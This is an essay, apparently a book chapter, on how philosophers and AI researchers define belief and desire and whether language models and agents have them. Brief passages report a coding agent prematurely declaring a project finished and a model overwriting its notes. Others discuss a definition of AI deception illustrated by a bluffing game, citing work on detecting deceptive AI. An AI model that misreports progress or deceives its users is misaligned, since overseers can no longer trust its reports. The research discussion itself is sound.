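A cautious agent reconsiders its intentions after every action, while a bold agent finishes its current plan first. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared the two kinds in 1991 in a simulated grid, where agents scored points by reaching holes before they disappeared. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the grid changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they abandoned hopeless plans sooner and noticed new opportunities.

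Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when something important had changed. Rao and Georgeff's design assumes that it can recognise such changes instantly. But a programmer has to specify in advance that a barrier across the corridor matters to the delivery robot and a new poster on the wall does not. This raises Bar-Hillel's question again of how a machine finds the relevant facts.

### What "belief" means in these programs

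A belief in a BDI program is a stored sentence whose role the programmer has fixed. We can find out whether "A is open" can guide the robot's actions by searching its rules for conditions that mention open corridors. If the robot also stores "A is green" but no part of the program uses colours, that sentence cannot affect what it does. We can learn all this by reading the robot's code, whereas with the agent that booked the garden lunch we had to change the forecast and see whether the booking changed.

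The robot's sentence is about the corridor because of the robot's camera and the software that deletes the sentence when a barrier appears. The rules alone do not determine what the sentence is about, since the robot would behave the same way if the programmer replaced the word "open" with "q17" throughout the program. McCarthy made a similar point in his reply to Bar-Hillel, explaining that he had chosen the symbol "at" only as a convenient reminder. McCarthy's thermostat also has a sensor, but the robot's sentence can serve many goals.

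Fixed roles also make these programs rigid. If both corridors are closed and no rule covers asking someone to move a barrier, the robot has nothing to try. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) describe planners, which instead build a new sequence of actions from descriptions of the goal, the environment and the available actions. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed an early planner, STRIPS, in 1971, and the robot Shakey used it. Rao and Georgeff avoided reasoning from scratch while the agent was running because there is no limit to how long it might take, and aircraft keep moving during that time. They also found hand-written plans easy to change. In an air-combat simulation, changing the pilots' tactics took two months when they were written in FORTRAN and less than a day once they were written as BDI plans.

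Rao and Georgeff's practical system also limits beliefs to simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if", so it cannot record that a parcel is in either room 3 or room 4. Deleting a belief does not necessarily remove conclusions the program has already drawn from it. Suppose the robot inferred from "A is open" that it would arrive by noon, and stored that conclusion. It will still believe this after it sees the barrier, unless the programmer has provided for this case.

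### Language agents with written beliefs

Language models can suggest plans that no programmer wrote and work with sentences that no one has put into a formal language. Some designers add a language model to a BDI program without letting the model control the program. In ChatBDI, which Andrea Gatti, Viviana Mascardi and Angelo Ferrando presented in 2025, a language model translates between ordinary sentences and the formal messages that BDI agents exchange. The agents still use their own rules to choose their actions.

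In other designs, the language model does the interpreter's work and text files hold the beliefs and goals. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a design for coding projects too long for one context window. In one project, the first session wrote a file listing more than 200 features the finished program should have, marked them all as failing, and started a progress file. Each later session read both files, worked on a feature and updated the files. Before the engineers introduced the list, a later session would sometimes see that much of the work was done and declare the project finished. Coding agents now routinely read files of instructions and notes when they start work.

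Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents have beliefs and desires by design. One of their examples is a simulated town of 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. The program records in English what each character observes. It then retrieves the records that seem relevant and has a language model write what the character concludes, plans and does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the stored sentences have the roles that everyday psychology gives to beliefs and desires, because they change with observation and together produce plans and actions. If they are right, we can find out what such an agent believes by reading its files, without examining the network's activations.

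The main objection is that a text file guides action only if the model uses it. The delivery robot cannot choose corridor A unless "A is open" is among its beliefs, because its interpreter has to match the rule's condition. Nothing in the program around a language model forces the model to act on a note, and the program may fail to retrieve the note at all. In Park's town, a character named Isabella invited twelve others to a Valentine's Day party, and five came. When the researchers questioned the other seven, three said they had been busy, but four said they were interested in the party and had made no plan to go. A model may also overwrite a file inappropriately. Anthropic's engineers stored the feature list as structured data because the model was less likely to do this than with an ordinary document.

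A programmer could add the line "Always act on these notes" to the file, but the model may ignore that line too.

People also sometimes fail to use what they believe. The man who walked past the postbox with his letter still believed that the postbox was there, so occasional lapses do not show that language agents lack beliefs. A note would have much of the role of a belief if the agent usually acted on it in a way that suited its goals. We can establish this for the delivery robot from its design, but not for a language agent, because how the agent uses its notes depends on what the model learned in training.

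## What counts as a belief in the functional sense

The delivery robot's programmer decides what counts as a belief by writing the rules that use it. A system that learned its behaviour has no such rules for us to read, so we need a definition that doesn't depend on them. It is unclear whether to define belief or desire first, because the obvious definition of each seems to rely on the other. A belief would be whatever combines with a desire to produce an action, and a desire would be defined the same way in terms of belief.

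### Stalnaker's paired definitions

In 1984 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined both at once. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, quotes the two definitions, which in simpler words are:

- Someone desires that p if she tends to act in ways that would bring p about, supposing that all her beliefs were true.
- Someone believes that p if she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires, supposing that p and her other beliefs were true.

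Each definition mentions the other state. This would be a vicious circle if we had to know a person's desires before her beliefs and her beliefs before her desires. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) showed how to define several terms together instead. He imagined a detective telling the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. X was once Body's business partner, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe. The guests have never heard these names, and the story describes X partly through Z and Z partly through X. They understand it because it also mentions things they know about, such as attics, bombs and Mr Body. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and no other three people did, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

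Lewis treated everyday psychology as a story of this kind. We collect the things everyone knows about beliefs and desires, and put letters in place of the two words. A very short version might be:

There are states B and D such that

1. seeing rain typically puts a person in state B towards "it is raining";
2. a person in state D towards q, and in state B towards "if I do p, then q", typically does p unless another D state outweighs this one;
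3. a person in state B towards p and towards "if p then q" typically enters state B towards q.

Beliefs are then whatever plays the role of B, and desires are whatever plays the role of D. Defining beliefs and desires in terms of each other is harmless here because the definitions also refer to rain and actions, which we can identify without knowing anyone's beliefs.

But the same action can fit more than one combination of beliefs and desires. Someone who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off. She could instead want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Stalnaker's two definitions fit both descriptions. He therefore added the requirement that, under optimal conditions, a person believes that p only if p is true, and because it is true. Her state came from years of umbrellas keeping her dry, so it is not a belief that they attract rain.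 In *Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker, 2004), he explains that Lewis's method needs a similar supplement when we use it to interpret a whole language, because if words can stand for any collection of things, we can make almost any consistent theory true.

Stalnaker's definitions also attribute too many beliefs. Pettit (1998), in *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory*, points out that everyone acts as if the truths of mathematics hold, since they hold in every possible world. A child who has never heard of prime numbers would therefore count as believing that there are infinitely many of them. Pettit concludes that acting as if p is necessary for believing p, but ordinary belief involves some further relation to p. Philosophers disagree about whether that further element is inside the believer.

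### Belief as the state that plays the role

David Armstrong wrote in 1968 that a mental state is primarily a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Lewis held a similar view, and both identified a belief with the inner state, neural or otherwise, that actually plays the belief role.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) expresses a simple version of this role as two probabilities:

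P(belief | state of the world) and P(action | earlier belief, goal)

An observer who knows both can infer what an agent probably believes from what it does. The model assumes that the agent sees everything correctly, so it leaves out false beliefs.

Lewis held that a state can be a belief if most of what everyone knows about beliefs is true of it, although he admitted that a "near enough" fit is hard to analyse. He also thought that mental terms either all refer to something or none do, so a system in which nothing resembled a desire would have no beliefs either. On this account, to refute the claim that a system has beliefs, we would have to show that no set of its states comes close to playing all the roles of beliefs, desires and other mental states.

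### Belief as a representation

Representationalists also require the state to represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe several theories of what this takes. Fred Dretske started from the kind of information that smoke carries about fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p, given that state and suitable background conditions, is 1. A state that always met this condition could never be false, so Dretske held that what a state represents depends on the information it carried while the system was learning to use it.

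For example, a dog may learn that the sound of a certain engine means its owner is home, so that hearing it puts the dog in a state that sends it running to the door. If a neighbour buys the same model of car, the sound will put the dog in the same state and the dog will run to the door, but this time it will be wrong.

Jerry Fodor held that a representation counts as a belief only if it causes behaviour and takes part in recognisable reasoning. He thought representations had a sentence-like structure, which let a mind infer "I can reach room 12" from "corridor A is open" and "if corridor A is open, I can reach room 12". On either theory, an accurate but unused sentence, like the delivery robot's "A is green", is not a belief.

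### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel holds in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that believing something consists in being disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways. Dispositionalist accounts like this one don't require any particular kind of inner state. His earlier *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will go to the fridge if she wants a beer, be surprised if there is none, and conclude that there is beer in the house. The list of such dispositions is endless, and each has exceptions. For example, she may deny having any beer if she doesn't want to share it.

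Schwitzgebel compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her sociable, but being an extravert is just being disposed to act and feel as extraverts do. Having a belief is likewise just having a certain pattern of dispositions. To show that someone lacks a belief, we would have to show that she lacks most of those dispositions across many situations, without an excuse such as paralysis. Someone with half of them is an in-between case.

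Schwitzgebel's main argument is about why we use the word "belief". Suppose Trina and Jordan would do, feel and infer the same things about plaid dungarees, but have very different internal architectures. If "belief" applied only to Trina, we would soon invent a word for what the two of them share, and we would use it more than "belief". Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that a scientific account should describe the structures that produce behaviour. Schwitzgebel answers that an account based on human structures would explain little about aliens or machines.

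This is a good answer, but it leaves a problem about causes. Schwitzgebel notes that we can explain events by dispositions, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile. But Davidson's exerciser may have the full pattern for two beliefs, that exercise will help him lose weight and that it will help his back. We cannot tell from the patterns which belief got him out of the house today.

Schwitzgebel's full account includes conscious feelings such as surprise. For machines that may have none, he defines a substitute, *belief\**, that leaves them out. A language model has a belief\* that p if:

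- it reliably affirms p when someone asks;
- it often brings p in when p bears on another question;
- it rarely denies p or professes not to know;
- it usually draws the obvious conclusions from p and its other beliefs\*;
- it keeps all these tendencies until it meets evidence against p.

Robots can have beliefs\* too. Suppose someone secretly moves the pills that a nursing robot left in a drawer. If the robot goes to the drawer at pill time, tells people the pills should be there and starts searching for them, it had a false belief\* about where they were.

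*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) turned part of this idea into a test of whether a model that accepts A and "if A then B" also accepts B. The researchers cautioned that question-answering gives only a narrow view of what a model believes.

### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they ask which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of it. Daniel Dennett assumes that a system has the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and the beliefs it ought to have, given those needs and what it can perceive. He then predicts that it will act rationally. Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume that most of a speaker's beliefs are true and fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain that this assumption applies to certain kinds of question. Someone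 learning an unknown language from its speakers, for example, should ask whether it is raining before asking about monetary policy.

An attribution of beliefs and desires fails if it predicts behaviour badly, or if we could predict the behaviour just as well without it. Dennett illustrated the second case with a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew that it would not move.

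Interpretationists say that passing this test is what belief is, but David Chalmers uses the test only to define a new term, quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour lets us interpret it as believing that p, under a suitable scheme of interpretation. We can therefore say that the agent that booked an indoor table quasi-believed it would rain, without settling whether real belief requires consciousness or an inner representation. People have quasi-beliefs too, so the term does not imply that a system lacks real beliefs.

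The new word leaves some disputes open. Someone can argue that a system's behaviour is too erratic to interpret, and rival interpretations may fit the same behaviour, as in the umbrella calculations.

### The thermostat

McCarthy's thermostat comes close to meeting Stalnaker's definitions. Its strip bends because the room is cold, and this switches on the heating, which would satisfy a desire for warmth if the room were cold. We can also change its goal with the dial. The definitions exclude it mainly because Stalnaker meant them for potentially rational agents.

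A thermostat falls far short of having beliefs on Lewis's account, because its "belief" leads to no other beliefs and works with only one kind of goal. Its metal strip carries information about temperature, but an engineer gave the strip that job, and Dretske requires that the job come from learning. The thermostat also does no reasoning of the kind Fodor had in mind. Schwitzgebel's account excludes it because it has almost none of the dispositions of a person who thinks a room is cold. Dennett, by contrast, was willing to count it as a very simple believer.

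McCarthy defended his view by treating mental qualities one at a time. He refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", since a machine might have beliefs without humour, love or beliefs about its own beliefs. This is a reasonable policy for describing machines. But if the bent strip in a thermostat is enough for belief, learning that a language model has beliefs tells us very little about it.

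### The machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that behaves as richly as a person in conversation but has trivial workings. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it could talk sensibly about anything.

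Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. If the user had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of 30 turns would need about 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine be conceivable, because it is aimed at definitions of intelligence in terms of behaviour.

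On functional-role and representationalist accounts, the machine has no beliefs about rain. Its replies about umbrellas, picnics and wet plants come from separate entries, so no single state contributes to them all. If we changed the entry for its rain forecast, its advice about the picnic would stay the same.

The machine seems to have beliefs\*, since its answers would be consistent and stable and would contain the right conclusions. It would also have quasi-beliefs, and an interpretationist who considers only behaviour would have to call it a believer. If it had no experiences, it would be at best an in-between case on Schwitzgebel's full account.

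Defenders of these accounts can accept the result, as Schwitzgebel does for behaviour-based views when he says that even a block of balsa wood would believe things if it always acted like a believer. They can also add a condition about how the behaviour arises. Pettit, citing Block, thinks a behavioural definition almost certainly must require the dispositions to be organised in a certain way. This excludes the table but makes the definition depend partly on what happens inside. The disagreement matters less in practice because a machine of realistic size cannot store every conversation and has to reuse some of what it stores. Rich behaviour is therefore evidence of inner organisation, though not proof.

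### Four criteria for learned systems

Herrmann and Levinstein wanted criteria for belief that researchers could apply to a language model. Bets can help reveal a person's beliefs, but a language model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter its activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein looked for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. A researcher might find one with a probe, a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's activations. They proposed four requirements for such a state, which it can meet to varying degrees.

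*Accuracy* means the state should usually be right about settled facts that the model could have learned. If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, many of them should be true. But a state can be accurate without tracking truth. On a list of well-known facts, "true" coincides with "easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists", so a probe might have found either of those instead of truth. Accuracy also can't be part of what makes something a belief, since we could give a model many false beliefs by training it on lies. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

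*Coherence* means that the state should respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and "the cup is not to the right of the dog" as false. We can test this even when we don't know the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the state should not mark both as true. Coherence is too weak on its own, because a state that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would also be coherent.

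*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the state should work across subjects. A probe trained on sentences about cities should also work on sentences about numbers. This requirement is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model might track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of truth.

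*Use* means that the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. For example, suppose a model has the information that it is raining and must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone who wants to stay dry. We then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief. Testing for use is difficult because the output also depends on goals. More accurate beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, but the two will say different things.

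The use criterion comes closest to the functional definition of belief. The other three criteria mostly help researchers find a candidate belief and check what it represents. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether beliefs must also persist over time.

### Acting as though one had observed it

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed that an agent believes that p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that p is false. This definition requires no access to the agent's activations.

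*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this to a simple game. The first player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only that player knows which. It either defends or retreats. The second player sees this move and decides whether to attack, which benefits it only if the first player is weak. The first player scores 2 if the second does not attack. It also scores 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

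The second player's best policy is to attack only if the first player retreats. A weak first player therefore scores 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it bluffs by defending. The second player then holds back, as it would if it had seen that its opponent was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that its opponent was weak. By Ward's definition, the second player falsely believes that its opponent is strong.

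Under this definition, a person can count as believing something when she is only acting on the odds. The woman from the earlier calculation has a credence of 0.3 in rain and takes her umbrella. She would also take it if she had observed that it was going to rain, and would leave it at home if she had observed that it was not. By the definition, she therefore "believes" that it will rain, although she thinks it probably won't. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the concept as "acceptance", a term that fits her better.

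If an agent would act the same way whether p was true or false, its behaviour does not show what it believes about p. An agent that books the indoor table whatever the forecast may still have a view about the weather, which might affect another decision. The definition also rules out believing both p and not-p in a single decision, since the agent's action would have to both match and differ from what it would do on observing not-p.

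Ward's definition applies only to agents, meaning systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. This excludes the thermostat, which would keep cooling a cold room if we connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater.

The table lists the tests for learned systems, including Schwitzgebel's.

| Criterion | Test | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Read the state for settled facts the system should know | The state does not track truth on those subjects |
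| Coherence | Compare reworded, negated and combined sentences | The state follows wording, or the system has no consistent view |
| Uniformity | Train a probe on one subject and try it on another | The probe has not found a general representation of truth |
| Use | Alter the state and see whether choices change to match | The information may be present without guiding action |
| Belief\* | Ask about p directly, indirectly and repeatedly | The system lacks the stable pattern, though it may still store p |
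| Ward's definition | Compare the action with what the agent does after observing p and after observing not-p | The agent is not acting on p, or this decision cannot reveal its belief |

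## Arguments over whether language models meet the definitions

Some philosophers conclude that language models plainly have beliefs, and others conclude that they could not. Their arguments draw on what the models can do in conversation and on how developers build and train them. Many of the disagreements depend on which definition of belief each writer accepts.

### Answering questions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what anyone can see a chatbot do. Their argument has two premises:

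1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. It also makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, and a user replies that Gareth Evans did, it admits the error and changes its answer.
2. These abilities bring others with them. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions need intentions, and intentions need goals.

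Proponents of one argument conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans. The argument's second premise does not depend on functionalism or any other theory of mind. The proponents treat each step as a reasonable inference that strong contrary evidence could overturn.

An opponent can deny that a chatbot really answers anything, or say that it answers without knowing, as a speaking clock does. Cappelen and Dever reply that we should start from observation rather than theory, since we can tell that other people have minds without examining their neurons. But Ned Block's imaginary lookup machine would also output the capital of France and produce apologies for its mistakes. If learning how that machine works would make us stop saying that it understands, then inner workings matter. Cappelen and Dever, however, hold that their conclusions do not depend on the details of how ChatGPT works.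 Good answers are still evidence of belief in real systems, but experiments on those systems could outweigh that evidence.

### New names for new things

Alison Gopnik and others have compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people wrote without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend this comparison against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. A program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another from its files. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", would be new and false, but it would still mean something because its words and grammar come from sentences that people meant.

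Invented names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. This suggests the following argument:

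1. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in this text.
2. On a standard theory, introducing a new name for something requires an intention to refer to it.
3. No human being supplied that intention.
4. So the model had it.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people who might have supplied the intention instead. The people who rate a model's replies during post-training might have supplied it, but models without that training could probably do the task too. The developers might intend all the model's words to refer, as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to refer to a temperature. But another team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its text would seem just as meaningful. The user might have the intention, but a random text generator could have produced the same request by chance. If a reader's interpretation were enough, a frog that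 made a noise like "rain" before wet nights would be speaking English.

The argument depends on its first premise, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a reply that rejects it, on which most of a model's text is meaningful but the names it invents are not. The reply is odd, because readers seem to understand exactly who Marion Starlight is, but it is not absurd. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat the case as some evidence, but not proof, that models have intentions.

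The claim that language models have beliefs finds more support in interpretationism. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can predict that it will say Lu reads French. If it then makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. Attributing beliefs to the model makes these predictions easy, whereas nobody could work them out by hand from its weights. The attribution would fail if the model contradicted itself on every topic, not just Lu.

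### Whether a model can mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also connect meaning with intention but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions, and that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models cannot have such intentions.

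To support the claim about words, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and takes her to be talking about the equipment, but what she said still seems false. Her intention therefore helped to fix what "bat" meant. She need not have thought about this intention, as long as her concept of the animal, rather than of the equipment, led her to speak.

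Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no such concepts because it turns "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever meaning the writer had in mind. But this is true only of the list the network starts with. Attention then changes the list, so the numbers for "bat" can differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that any set of such lists has many possible interpretations. The same is true of patterns of firing in Sita's brain, so this cannot by itself show that a model lacks concepts.

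A model might have beliefs even if its words were meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who recites French sentences without knowing French may mean nothing by them but still has beliefs and desires.

### Only predicting the next word

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that a bare model, meaning the trained network without the program around it, has no beliefs:

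1. A bare model only says which words are likely to follow a given text.
2. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.
3. Nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them in the light of evidence from the world, and a bare model cannot do this.

To support the second premise, Shanahan pointed out that a model may equally "know" that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", although "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact.

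Cappelen and Dever object to the word "only", for much the same reason that Millière and Buckner reject the redescription fallacy. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, makes a similar point using David Marr's work on vision. We can describe how people sense temperature by saying what the sense is for, how it compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or which nerves carry the signals. All three descriptions can be true at once, and in the same way "it predicts tokens" and "it believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" can both be true of a language model.

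Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. A network that has to continue a physics textbook will probably do better if it represents some physics. Shanahan had anticipated this reply and answered that no mechanism inside a bare model can be sensitive to truth, because the model has nothing outside the text to check its words against. This claim seems too strong. What people write about rivers and borders depends largely on where those are, so a mechanism that predicts the writing could track the truth indirectly.

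Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a related doubt in 2020. They imagined a clever octopus that listens in on the messages two islanders send each other through an undersea cable, and learns to imitate one of them. An islander then describes a catapult she has invented. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not say anything useful about the catapult, because it has never seen anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus represents, but they note that it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Many models now also take images as input, so the comparison with the octopus fits them less closely.

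Shanahan was more open to the idea that larger systems have beliefs. He thought it made sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, although he denied that a simple question-answering program has any. He saw a stronger case for a program that regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected itself. He also said that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that checked its guesses about a picture and retrained itself on its mistakes. He still urged caution, because people learn to talk about belief while sharing a world with other speakers.

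Coding agents now write a program, run its tests, read in the output that some failed, and change the code. They respond to evidence about something outside the model, so Shanahan's third premise is a much weaker objection to them than to a model on its own. His point about a shared human world still applies, but it concerns what the word "belief" requires.

### Changing its mind

The philosopher Grace Helton argued in 2018 that believing something requires being able to revise it. On Goldstein and Levinstein's reconstruction, her argument has two premises:

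1. You believe something only if you ought to change your mind when you get strong evidence against it.
2. You ought to do something only if you can.

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to change its mind and therefore to have no beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn from its context. If we give it the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then the name Marie Curie, it can work out that we want her nationality. They cite a 2021 experiment in which GPT-2, an early model, got better at tasks like this as it saw more examples, much as an ideal statistical reasoner would. A model can also accept a correction, as ChatGPT did when corrected about *The Varieties of Reference*. It loses the correction when the conversation ends, though people also forget things.

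They suggest that Helton's argument leaves room for occurrent beliefs in a model's activations, but not for standing beliefs in its weights. This would have an odd result for the agent that booked an indoor table. The forecast in its context could produce a belief, since a new forecast would change that belief, but its stored knowledge that rain spoils garden lunches could not, although the booking depended on both. Memory files complicate the division between activations and weights, because an agent can record a correction in one session and use it in the next.

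### Text, actions and borrowed goals

A further objection is that beliefs guide actions, but language models only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can pick out a bag of potato chips from the objects on a counter. The two also argue that producing text can be a way of acting, since a person who could only type could still order food, hire a lawyer or end a friendship.

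Experiments with games provide some evidence of planning in text. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to propose more generous splits if it had already played the other role. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a job into parts, write a plan, work through it over many steps and try something else when it fails. The objection that models only produce text was reasonable for the chatbots of 2022, but it is weak when applied to these agents.

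Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate to attribute desires to agents, partly because an agent gets its goals from a user's prompt. This would matter if a desire had to be the agent's own, but none of the definitions in the previous section says where a desire has to come from. The functional definition depends on whether the goal combines with the agent's beliefs to determine what the agent does. An employee whose manager tells her to cut the travel budget, for example, may pursue that goal as resourcefully as if she had thought of it herself.

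Goldstein and Levinstein take more seriously a worry they attribute to Raphaël Millière, that post-training produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence an agent, and it may have no settled way of ranking them. If small changes in wording determine which influence the agent follows, no single set of desires will explain what it does. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have firm dispositions to act.

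### Pretence and the chat game

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, but wants to explain how people can learn from them. A user can learn from Siri, for example, that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou. Mallory argues that the user does so by playing a game of make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to pretend that Italy is a boot, and we learn where the town is. In the same way, we pretend that the chatbot is speaking to us.

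Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA, his simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded. Mallory thinks the secretary was playing along, since she had watched Weizenbaum work on the program for months. Mallory does not claim that users are never deluded. In a survey Shevlin cites, about a third of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Those people do not seem to have been pretending, although a person could take a chatbot's words to be meaningful without thinking it conscious.

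Mallory's view is about the words of chatbots that existed in 2023, and he treats what their networks represent as a separate question. We could extend his view to agents by saying that we only pretend they have beliefs. Shevlin objects to views of this kind on the grounds that we can make sense of a character in a play because the author and actors have real beliefs and intentions. It is harder to explain by pretence alone why an agent takes in new information and acts on it consistently. Mallory notes that a banana can serve as Brutus's dagger on stage, but it will not cut a rope. An agent, by contrast, can really repair a program.

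Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, attributes millions of beliefs to a language model but only one basic desire. Like Daniel Dennett, he asks which attributions help us predict what a system will do. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married, and it named Berdychiv in Ukraine. It then said that he was not in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, though in another trial it said he married in Paris.

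His argument about desires is:

1. We should attribute no more desires to a system than we need to predict its behaviour.
2. A model has no needs that it could meet by informing or comforting anyone.
3. We can predict its replies just as well if its only aim is to play a "chat game", in which a player gives responses that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation.

Frankish thinks people's conversation might fit this description too, but we attribute more desires to people because of what they do besides talk. By the same standard, we may need to attribute more desires to language-model agents. He could reply that an agent is playing a larger game, in which it carries out whatever task it is given.

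We can sometimes test whether an agent has a further goal. Suppose the restaurant's website crashes while the agent is booking the indoor table. An agent that wanted only to give a cooperative reply could report the crash and stop. An agent that also wanted the guests to stay dry would be more likely to try again later or look for another restaurant.

### Disputes about definitions and disputes about facts

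The positions lead us to expect different things, though not always about the same subject:

| Position | What we should expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Cappelen and Dever | A system that reliably answers questions about Paris can also use what it knows to plan a trip there |
| Lederman and Mahowald | A model's later statements about an invented name continue to fit one person or thing |
| Shanahan, on bare models | Internal states follow what people tend to write, even when it is false |
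| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No internal difference between the two meanings of "bat" explains what a model writes |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | A model may represent a fact accurately without the fact steadily guiding its choices |
| Mallory | Most users who treat a chatbot as a speaker are playing along and would not sincerely say that it is one |
| Frankish | A chatbot's replies show no aim beyond being cooperative in the conversation |

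No experiment would settle some of these disagreements. Two people could agree about everything a model does and everything in its activations and still disagree about whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Disagreements about whether belief requires consciousness, a shared human life or goals of one's own are also mainly about what "belief" means.

Shevlin suggests that the right definition of belief depends on what we are trying to explain. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that evidence against a belief makes people feel bad, and that beliefs grow stronger with repetition. Language models probably lack beliefs of that kind. Shevlin compares choosing between a human definition and a broader one to defining vision in biology. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different types of cell, so a definition that required the vertebrate type would be useful for studying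 vertebrates but exclude insects.

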